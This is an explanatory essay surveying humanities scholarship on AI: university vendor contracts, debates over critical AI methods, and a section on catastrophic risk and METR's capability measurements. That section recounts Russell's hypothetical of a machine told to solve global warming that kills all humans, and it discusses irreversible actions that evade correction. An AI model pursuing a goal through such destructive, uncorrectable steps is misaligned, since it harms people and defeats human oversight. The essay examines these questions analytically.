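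They were right that universities would rent much more. In February 2025 the California State University system announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu to more than 460,000 students under an 18-month contract worth about $17 million. But OpenAI says that it does not train its models on ChatGPT Edu conversations by default, so this contract lacks the second step of the imaginary pitch. UC San Diego is a poor example of a rented university, because it ran TritonGPT on an open model at its own supercomputer center. But few colleges have a supercomputer center, and those with the least money are likely to depend most on vendors.

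Kirschenbaum and Raley think universities had been heading this way for a long time, and they do not blame the technology itself. They write that "if 'AI' didn't exist it would be necessary to invent it". In a note added during copyediting, they extend the argument to the private security firms that universities hired during the campus protests of spring 2024. That makes the theory harder to test, because almost any outside contract could count as evidence for it. The claim that vendors will train models on a college's lectures and sell them back is narrower, and anyone with access to the contracts could check it.

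Foreign-language departments may be the first affected. Kirschenbaum and Raley recall that an administrator at West Virginia University proposed replacing language instructors with an app. Ledesma, who teaches Spanish at the University of Illinois, explains that basic language courses help pay for research and teaching on literature and culture. Enrollments in the basic courses were already falling, and students may think machine translation makes them unnecessary. Ledesma adds that this could happen whether or not the software teaches anyone a language.

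Vadde finds the diagnosis "airtight" but is more hopeful about teachers, who can still influence whether and how their classes use these tools. When colleagues at Duke University asked if the English department should have a policy on AI, Vadde said no and left the choice to individual instructors. This works for assignments, but individual instructors cannot choose the university's course platform or decide what a vendor may do with recorded lectures. Kirschenbaum and Raley note that every such contract with a vendor is a negotiation, though they doubt that the faculty who remain in positions of authority will easily influence it.

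### Six scholarly responses

Kirschenbaum and Raley sort their profession's responses to AI into six kinds. They jokingly present each as a "foundation model" that scholars have fine-tuned, borrowing the industry's term for a large general model.

| Response | What scholars do | Kirschenbaum and Raley's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Study AI's history, economics, labor and environmental costs | Exposing harm may not change anything |
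| Engagement | Redesign courses and assignments | The work falls mostly on people with the least time |
| Data work | Trace the texts used in training and build better collections | The search for sources can end in property claims |
| Experimentation | Fine-tune models, build small datasets or sabotage training data | Companies' APIs restrict what outsiders can try |
| Evaluation | Judge the quality of models' output | Asking whether a person or a machine wrote it leads nowhere |
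| Professional and managerial work | Write reports, hold symposia and plan programs | Others have already decided much of the outcome |

Hua and Raley's fine-tuning of GPT-2 belongs under experimentation, and the essay itself belongs partly under professional work, as Kirschenbaum and Raley admit.

Kirschenbaum and Raley are hardest on critique. In their account, some scholars document the low pay of data cleaners or the environmental damage of resource extraction with an "enviable certainty" that exposure will bring structural change or at least principled refusal. Other critics conclude that the tools are unnecessary, unprofitable and bound to fail. Kirschenbaum and Raley allow that this may be true, but they advise critics to build theories on top of the new technical systems and "think from there", because a few companies already control the research and the resources.

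It is a useful warning against waiting for the industry to collapse, but it does not show that exposure fails. Exposure can matter locally. Vadde cites a report that the data centers serving GPT-4 in West Des Moines, Iowa, used 6 percent of their district's water. Residents and officials can use a figure like that when a company wants to build another data center. The advice to "think from there" is much less specific about what to do.

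### Raley's position on risk

In 2023 Hua and Raley complained that headlines presented AI as a single, mysterious and unstoppable thing, with people as its end users. They hoped to widen public involvement "beyond instrumental use and risk assessment alike". They also acknowledged that language models could do harm, and wrote of disinformation, hate speech and even autonomous weapons.

Hua and Raley's 2020 article on AI Dungeon borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to solve global warming might do so by killing all the humans. They took this as a reason to care about the steps a machine takes as well as its result. They saw a better model in AI Dungeon, where players could inspect and undo each step of a story.

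The game is a limited answer to Russell's problem. "Revert" works because the story is only text, the player sees every line, and the program cannot prevent the change. A machine that acts in the world could do something irreversible before anyone noticed. Russell himself proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. Hua and Raley's principle of checking each step is sensible, but it depends on people being able to see and reverse what the machine does.

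In the 2023 interview *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, Offert and Raley want critics to support arguments about risk with "practice and experiment" to make them more persuasive. The concerns they list include the exploitation of workers and political and social surveillance. As an example of a technical failure, they describe an image classifier that could not recognize a cow on a beach because it had learned to associate cows with green pasture. An experiment like this shows how a particular model fails, which a general warning about unreliable AI would not do.

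The two GPT-2 articles, the interview and the essays with Rhee, Samolsky and Kirschenbaum do not examine catastrophic risk at length, and they do not examine alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Kirschenbaum and Raley come close when they mention the fear that nonhuman agents able to redefine themselves threaten humanity. They treat this fear as part of the public reaction to AI and do not say whether it is well founded. They also state that their forecast for universities does not depend on claims about what the technology can do. It would therefore be wrong to cite these works as arguments that catastrophic risk is unreal.

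### Publicity and real danger

The link between warnings about AI and investment in it was still being debated in September 2026. In *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, Open Humanities (2026) asked whether talk of AI's dangers was hype or coincidence as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years.

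A third possibility is that a warning is true and the company still profits from it. Firms that sell smoke alarms, for example, benefit from a justified fear of fire. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could accept everything Kirschenbaum and Raley say about publicity and reply that a model's abilities do not depend on how its maker advertises it, and that the way to discover them is to test the model.

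The evidence for such warnings has improved since 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 with Anthropic's decision in 2026 to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. Many people in the industry dismissed OpenAI's warning. Anthropic's came with thousands of vulnerabilities that the model had found in operating systems and browsers. The makers of that software can check whether a flaw is real, regardless of what Anthropic gains from the announcement.

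METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures abilities more systematically. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and measures difficulty by how long those people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed this length doubling every four months for the leading models, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. This is the kind of evidence that Offert and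 Raley asked for, since it comes from experiments on specific models.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgment, Newsroom America reports. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code or mathematics because a program can check the answers, but this kind of training is harder when nobody can quickly judge whether an answer is good.

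A model with a longer time horizon can work alone for longer and do more before a person checks it. This does not make the model dangerous by itself, since a catastrophe would also require the model to pursue harmful ends, on its own or at someone's direction, and the safeguards to fail. If models also speed up AI research, their abilities may grow faster than the methods for controlling them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a speedup inside one company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation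 puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders cannot assess most of that evidence. METR could publish its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. Testing can assess danger separately from a company's publicity, but the company still controls how much of the evidence the public sees.

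## Defining critical AI and questioning it, 2023–2026

Critical AI is humanities research that explains and criticizes AI as a technology, a social practice and an idea. Raley and Rhee called it "a field in formation" when they introduced it to readers of *American Literature* in June 2023. Their special issue covers the period before August 2022, so it deals with models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM but not ChatGPT, which was released three months later.

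Raley and Rhee knew the objections to the term "AI". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, had written that it "falsely implies something singular and unprecedented", and the same statistical work draws a much smaller audience when it is called machine learning. They kept using the term out of "linguistic pragmatism". It is loose enough to cover the techniques as well as the companies, workers, laws and beliefs around them, and they wanted critics to study all of these.

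This requires three kinds of literacy. Technical literacy means being able to follow function calls, programming notebooks and code repositories. Sociocultural literacy means understanding how AI relates to new forms of capital and to a global class of technical managers. Historical literacy means knowing the origins of machine learning in fields such as cybernetics, probability and computer graphics. Few scholars have all three, so the plan depends on collaboration.

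Raley and Rhee close with five lines of inquiry:

| Line of inquiry | Subject |
|---|---|
| History | AI's long past, which enthusiasm about its future tends to hide |
| The human | How recommendation systems shape people, and whom ideas of "the human" exclude |
| Knowledge | Classification, calculation and automated decisions |
| Rhetoric and aesthetics | Art and fiction that shape beliefs about AI, especially works made with machine learning |
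| Interpretability | Why a system produced a particular result |

Interpretability is the closest of these to technical research. Raley and Rhee recall a Go match in which the program AlphaGo made a move that puzzled its developers, and an acclaimed schoolteacher who lost a job because of a system's unexplained decision. They ask literary scholars to connect such problems with hermeneutics, the tradition of interpreting texts. But for an engineer, "interpretation" means finding out which calculations led to a result, while for a critic it usually means working out what a text means. The teacher would need the engineer's explanation first, since it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what produced it.

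An appendix collects short statements by other researchers, who all write about AI but share little in method. David Berry treats AI as subordinate to capitalism and wants a "left computationalism" to change it. M. Beatrice Fazi asks whether computation might be a mode of thought in its own right. Colin Milburn would teach students to work with AI to produce better knowledge.

### Criticism by building

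Raley and Rhee's first example is Anna Ridler's artwork *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018). Ridler photographed thousands of tulips over three months in the Netherlands and labeled the photographs by hand with notes such as "dead" and "some stripes". She then used them to train a generative adversarial network for another work, *Mosaic Virus*. In such a network, a generator produces images and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts both, so the generator's tulips gradually become harder to distinguish from real ones.

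Anonymous workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, helped build ImageNet, the database behind much of the progress in image recognition. People who use ImageNet rarely think about those workers' judgments. Ridler's handwriting makes it obvious that somebody decided what counts as "some stripes", and a visitor can disagree.

Stephanie Dinkins's chatbot, trained on family oral histories, does something similar for text. Both artists criticize the industry by doing its work differently, and Raley and Rhee think this puts them in a good position to find a system's limits and explain them to the public. The works show that artists can make careful, personal datasets for a gallery, but not that anyone could build a general-purpose model that way. A chatbot trained on three people's memories cannot do most of what people now use language models for.

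### Snapshots

In their interview that year, Offert and Raley complained that critical AI had settled into "variations of speculative close reading". They thought its scholars mostly interpreted how companies, journalists and films portray AI, and neglected the models themselves.

Offert and Raley call their alternative critical machine learning studies. A model's abilities and behavior change when developers enlarge it or train it with more computation, so what a critic learns about one version will probably become obsolete with the next. They therefore want critics to study a "snapshot", one model at one moment. One example from their teaching is makeup meant to defeat facial recognition, which became popular on social media but works only against a narrow class of models. An essay on makeup as resistance to surveillance could miss this, and a reader who followed its advice might still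 be identifiable to a different system.

Offert and Raley's example of a classifier that missed a cow on a beach is a case of shortcut learning, in which a model solves a task efficiently but breaks the task's unstated rules. They connect this with "entangled" knowledge, in which one artificial neuron has many different functions. The connection is loose, because a classifier whose neurons each had only one function could learn the same shortcut if nearly every cow in its training photographs stood on grass. Their philosophical point still holds. In the classifier, pasture represented a cow, and philosophers have long asked how a representation differs from the thing it represents.

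When the interviewer asked what the humanities could contribute to machine learning, Offert and Raley politely rejected the question because it placed the humanities outside the subject. They quoted the computer scientist Phil Agre, who wrote that AI "is philosophy underneath". They want to improve criticism and have no interest in optimizing models or "helping out" computer science. This position keeps critics from simply serving engineers, but it is hard to maintain, because anyone who shows that a classifier relies on grass also tells its developers which photographs to add.

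Offert and Raley challenge the field's habits more than its definition, since Raley and Rhee had already asked critics to think "from within the actual techniques" of machine learning. Offert and Raley also exaggerate how quickly findings go out of date. Researchers have found that a language model's average prediction error falls in a regular pattern as developers add parameters, data and computation, across a wide range of sizes. Offert and Raley themselves acknowledge that sampling methods stay fairly consistent.

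### Three errors of method

Offert took the argument further with Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal of the University of Basel in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2025). They describe three bad habits in the field and include themselves among the offenders. They thank Raley for conversations.

One habit among critics is to generalize from a single output. Offert and Dhaliwal call this "humanities red teaming", after companies' practice of hiring people to attack their own systems. Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, even when the prompt specified five, and critics built arguments on the mistake. Newer generators no longer make it, which all but invalidates those arguments.

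A single output is also weak evidence about the model that produced it. If a language model answers a question wrongly 5 percent of the time, someone who asks it 20 times has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one wrong answer, which a writer can then present as typical. One output can show that a model is able to do something, such as give dangerous advice, but it cannot show how often the model does it.

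Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit partly to a careless reading of Alan Turing. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of correctly telling a computer from a person after five minutes of questions. Offert and Dhaliwal seem to reverse the figures when they say the computer should "win" with a likelihood of 70:30. But they are right that Turing's prediction was statistical and that testing it would take many conversations.

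Another habit is to rely on theories made for older kinds of computing. The term "black box", for example, comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback, and means a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. Offert and Dhaliwal object that AI models have a traceable history, because developers build each one from known methods and often from parts of earlier models. Critics who ignore this history and study a model only through its chat window form "folk theories" of how it works. They also help the companies, which benefit when their products seem mysterious and powerful. But Offert and Dhaliwal go too far when they say that calling models black boxes could not be further from the truth. They concede that nobody can easily tell from a network's weights what it does, and with a closed model outsiders do not even have the weights.

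The third error is to treat harm as the result of a simple chain of cause and effect. In the 2010s, critics of algorithms often started from a bad result and inferred a fault in the procedure behind it. Offert and Dhaliwal's main example is Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. They agree with Noble that the harms are structural and question only how a critic infers this from a bad result. The inference assumes that the same input always gives the same output, but websites now test different versions on different users, and language models add randomness.

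Offert and Dhaliwal suggest thinking of a "pipeline" in which datasets, databases and several models feed into one another. A false statement about a person might then come from the training data, a document the program looked up, an instruction the company added or chance. A critic would have to test each of these separately.

Studying snapshots does not prevent any of these errors. A critic can name the exact model and date and still generalize from one answer. The model is also only one part of a product, as players of AI Dungeon learned when new filters changed the game. Offert and Raley describe the critic as standing "on the outside, peering in at a complex system", which is close to the black-box view that Offert later criticized. A snapshot would be good evidence if the critic recorded the settings and surrounding software and repeated each prompt many times, though examining the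 model's weights would be better still.

Closed models make this difficult because a company can alter a model without changing its name, or withdraw it, after which nobody can repeat a study that used it. Offert and Raley say only that an API adds "further variables". By contrast, anyone can still run GPT-2 as it was in 2019, because its weights are public. Academic publishing is also slow. ChatGPT had been available for half a year by the time Raley and Rhee's special issue appeared.

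Critics could keep up with new models better by automating some of their work. The Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning, which Offert and Raley direct at Santa Barbara, scheduled a talk in May 2025 by James Smithies on ATLAS, an open-source program for running reproducible experiments on several language models and collections of text. Such a tool would let a critic repeat a study on each new model and see which findings still hold. A finding that no longer holds for newer models is still true of the model originally studied, which is enough for a historian but not for someone writing rules for current systems.

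### Other programs

Lauren Goodlad, a professor at Rutgers University, disagrees that models are changing too fast for general criticism. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (University of California Press, 2026), Goodlad calls the term "AI" Big Tech's "preferred rubric" for marketing statistical models and says that companies use version numbers to suggest that progress is inevitable. Goodlad and the computer scientist Matthew Stone edited a special issue on chatbots in 2024, and Goodlad still stands by nearly every sentence of it.

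Goodlad's questions come partly from the nineteenth century, which had enclosures, speculative bubbles, monopolies and attempts to rank people by statistics. Better models do not make these questions obsolete, because they are about ownership and power. But Goodlad is wrong to doubt that the technology is advancing quickly, as METR's measurements of model capabilities show. Goodlad is open to technical research, draws on linguistics, and supports finding patterns in well-chosen data for tasks such as radiology, but objects to the rush to put chatbots into classrooms and workplaces. The Rutgers initiative Critical AI, which publishes a journal of the same name, also has ties to the university's cognitive scientists and data scientists.

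In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2026) want to influence how developers build AI, which Offert and Raley decline to do. They make eight claims and attach advice to each. For example, they argue that no dataset can be fully representative, so developers should document the perspectives in the data they have. They also advise researchers who write about "culture" to state whether they mean a group of people or the works it produces. They illustrate their claim that bigger models are not always better with smaller ones, including a model that Ted Underwood and collaborators were training only on nineteenth-century English so that they could run counterfactual experiments on the past.

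Most of these claims are as general as those that Offert and Raley complained about, but some don't depend on the state of the models at a particular time. For example, a larger dataset still leaves out whatever nobody wrote down or preserved. The claim about size depends on the models available at the time, so it is safer as advice on choosing a tool than as a forecast.

Klein and colleagues also argue that humanities scholars should join collaborative projects at the start, receive credit as coauthors and have the grant pay for their time, students and staff. Otherwise, they warn, computer science will extract ideas from the humanities while the departments that produce those ideas decline. These terms answer much of Offert and Raley's objection to "helping out", because a coauthor with a budget has some say in choosing the research question.

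Martin has since tried such a partnership. She helped organize a workshop on culture and AI in Seoul in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, which accepted 44 of 247 proposals (Center for Digital Humanities at Princeton, *Princeton's Meredith Martin Co-Organized First-Ever ICML Workshop on Culture and AI*, 2026). Google DeepMind was among the institutions leading the workshop. Klein and colleagues had warned that a shortage of computing power lets companies capture research. Even in a partnership, a company that supplies the computing power can still decide which projects get it.

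In *What's "Critical" about "Critical AI"?*, Sano-Franchini (2026) asks what the word "critical" adds. Goodlad defined it in 2023 in terms of critical thinking, the rational evaluation of evidence. Maha Bali, who writes on AI literacy, included skepticism, attention to inequality and checking a model's output. Sano-Franchini finds both definitions too broad, because ordinary users already question what a chatbot tells them and adjust their prompts. Sano-Franchini takes a narrower meaning from the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, whose theorists examine the social order behind a practice and try to change it.

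Finding the classifier's mistake about the cow on the beach is critical in Goodlad's sense, since it is a judgment based on evidence. For Sano-Franchini it would be only functional knowledge until someone also asked who built the classifier, for what purpose and to whose disadvantage. These questions are useful for technical criticism, but political analysis also needs accurate technical knowledge. Sano-Franchini's essay, which began as a 2025 conference paper, states that the technology is "not improving" and gives this as a reason to doubt that its spread is inevitable, but that reason no longer holds.

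Hannes Bajohr, who teaches German at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from the generated text. His keynote at the Santa Barbara center's launch in January 2025 was titled "Surface Reading LLMs: Synthetic Text and its Styles". In literary studies, surface reading means attending to what a text openly presents instead of looking for something hidden beneath it. The center contrasts his approach with the analysis of a model's internals. Surface reading suits closed models because a critic can study their style without access to the weights. Bajohr also wrote the novel *Berlin, Miami* (2023) with a language model that he trained himself.

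### The Santa Barbara center and its conference

The Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning grew out of the working group that Offert and Raley discussed in their interview, and its statement of purpose repeats their wish to move beyond AI as a media discourse. The statement also says humanists should be involved because companies train large models on the cultural archive, so "almost all data is now cultural data". For the first meeting of its colloquium, in April 2025, the Center chose the paper by Klein and colleagues, which sets out a rival program.

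In a report for the center, *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, Leonard (2024) observes that scholars of critical AI gain credibility by arguing that AI is less revolutionary than its promoters claim, but rely on public excitement about AI for their funding. In 2024 the National Endowment for the Humanities awarded $2.72 million to five new research centers on AI. Leonard recommends "technospecificity" so that the research outlasts the boom. A first step would be to write "transformer-based language models are" instead of "AI is".

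Leonard and Offert organized the center's conference, "Critical AI Studies?", for October 9 and 10, 2026. The Center for the Humanities and Machine Learning's *Call for Contributions* presents it as an expansion of Raley and Rhee's call to examine the field. It begins with a warning from Alan Liu, a scholar of digital humanities, that shallow interdisciplinary work takes metaphors from another discipline and leaves its knowledge behind. Three groups of questions follow:

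- **Politics.** How can critics explain what is specific to AI's politics without turning the subject into a general critique of racial capitalism? Where does "neural exchange value" meet venture capital?
- **Interpretation.** How should critics read outputs that may not represent the model? How should they balance surface reading with the study of a model's internals, and respond to computer scientists' own work on interpretability?
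- **Theory.** Is AI just new material for existing theories, or does it require scholars to rework them, as Weatherby tries to do with structuralism?

"Neural exchange value" seems to compare money, which gives different goods a common measure, with the lists of numbers that let a model compare different words and images. Offert's book *Vector Media* is on a similar subject. UC Santa Barbara (2026) describes it as a history and theory of vector space.

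The conference program, *Critical AI Studies?*, lists fifteen talks on five panels and a keynote by Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University. One panel was entirely about ways of reading, with talks on "technical hermeneutics", paranoid reading and formalist techniques. Some of the other titles suggest the specificity that Offert and Raley had asked for. Xuenan Cao's talk was about the stories language models generate when prompted to take a Chinese, Russian, Iranian or US perspective. Sal Hagen's talk was about the difference in timing between models that produce text one token at a time and diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several steps.

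Leonard complained in 2024 that critical AI projects advertise their events online but seldom report what happened at them. The center posted a short *HUML Launch Event Recap* in 2025, but by early December 2026 it had apparently published no account of the conference.
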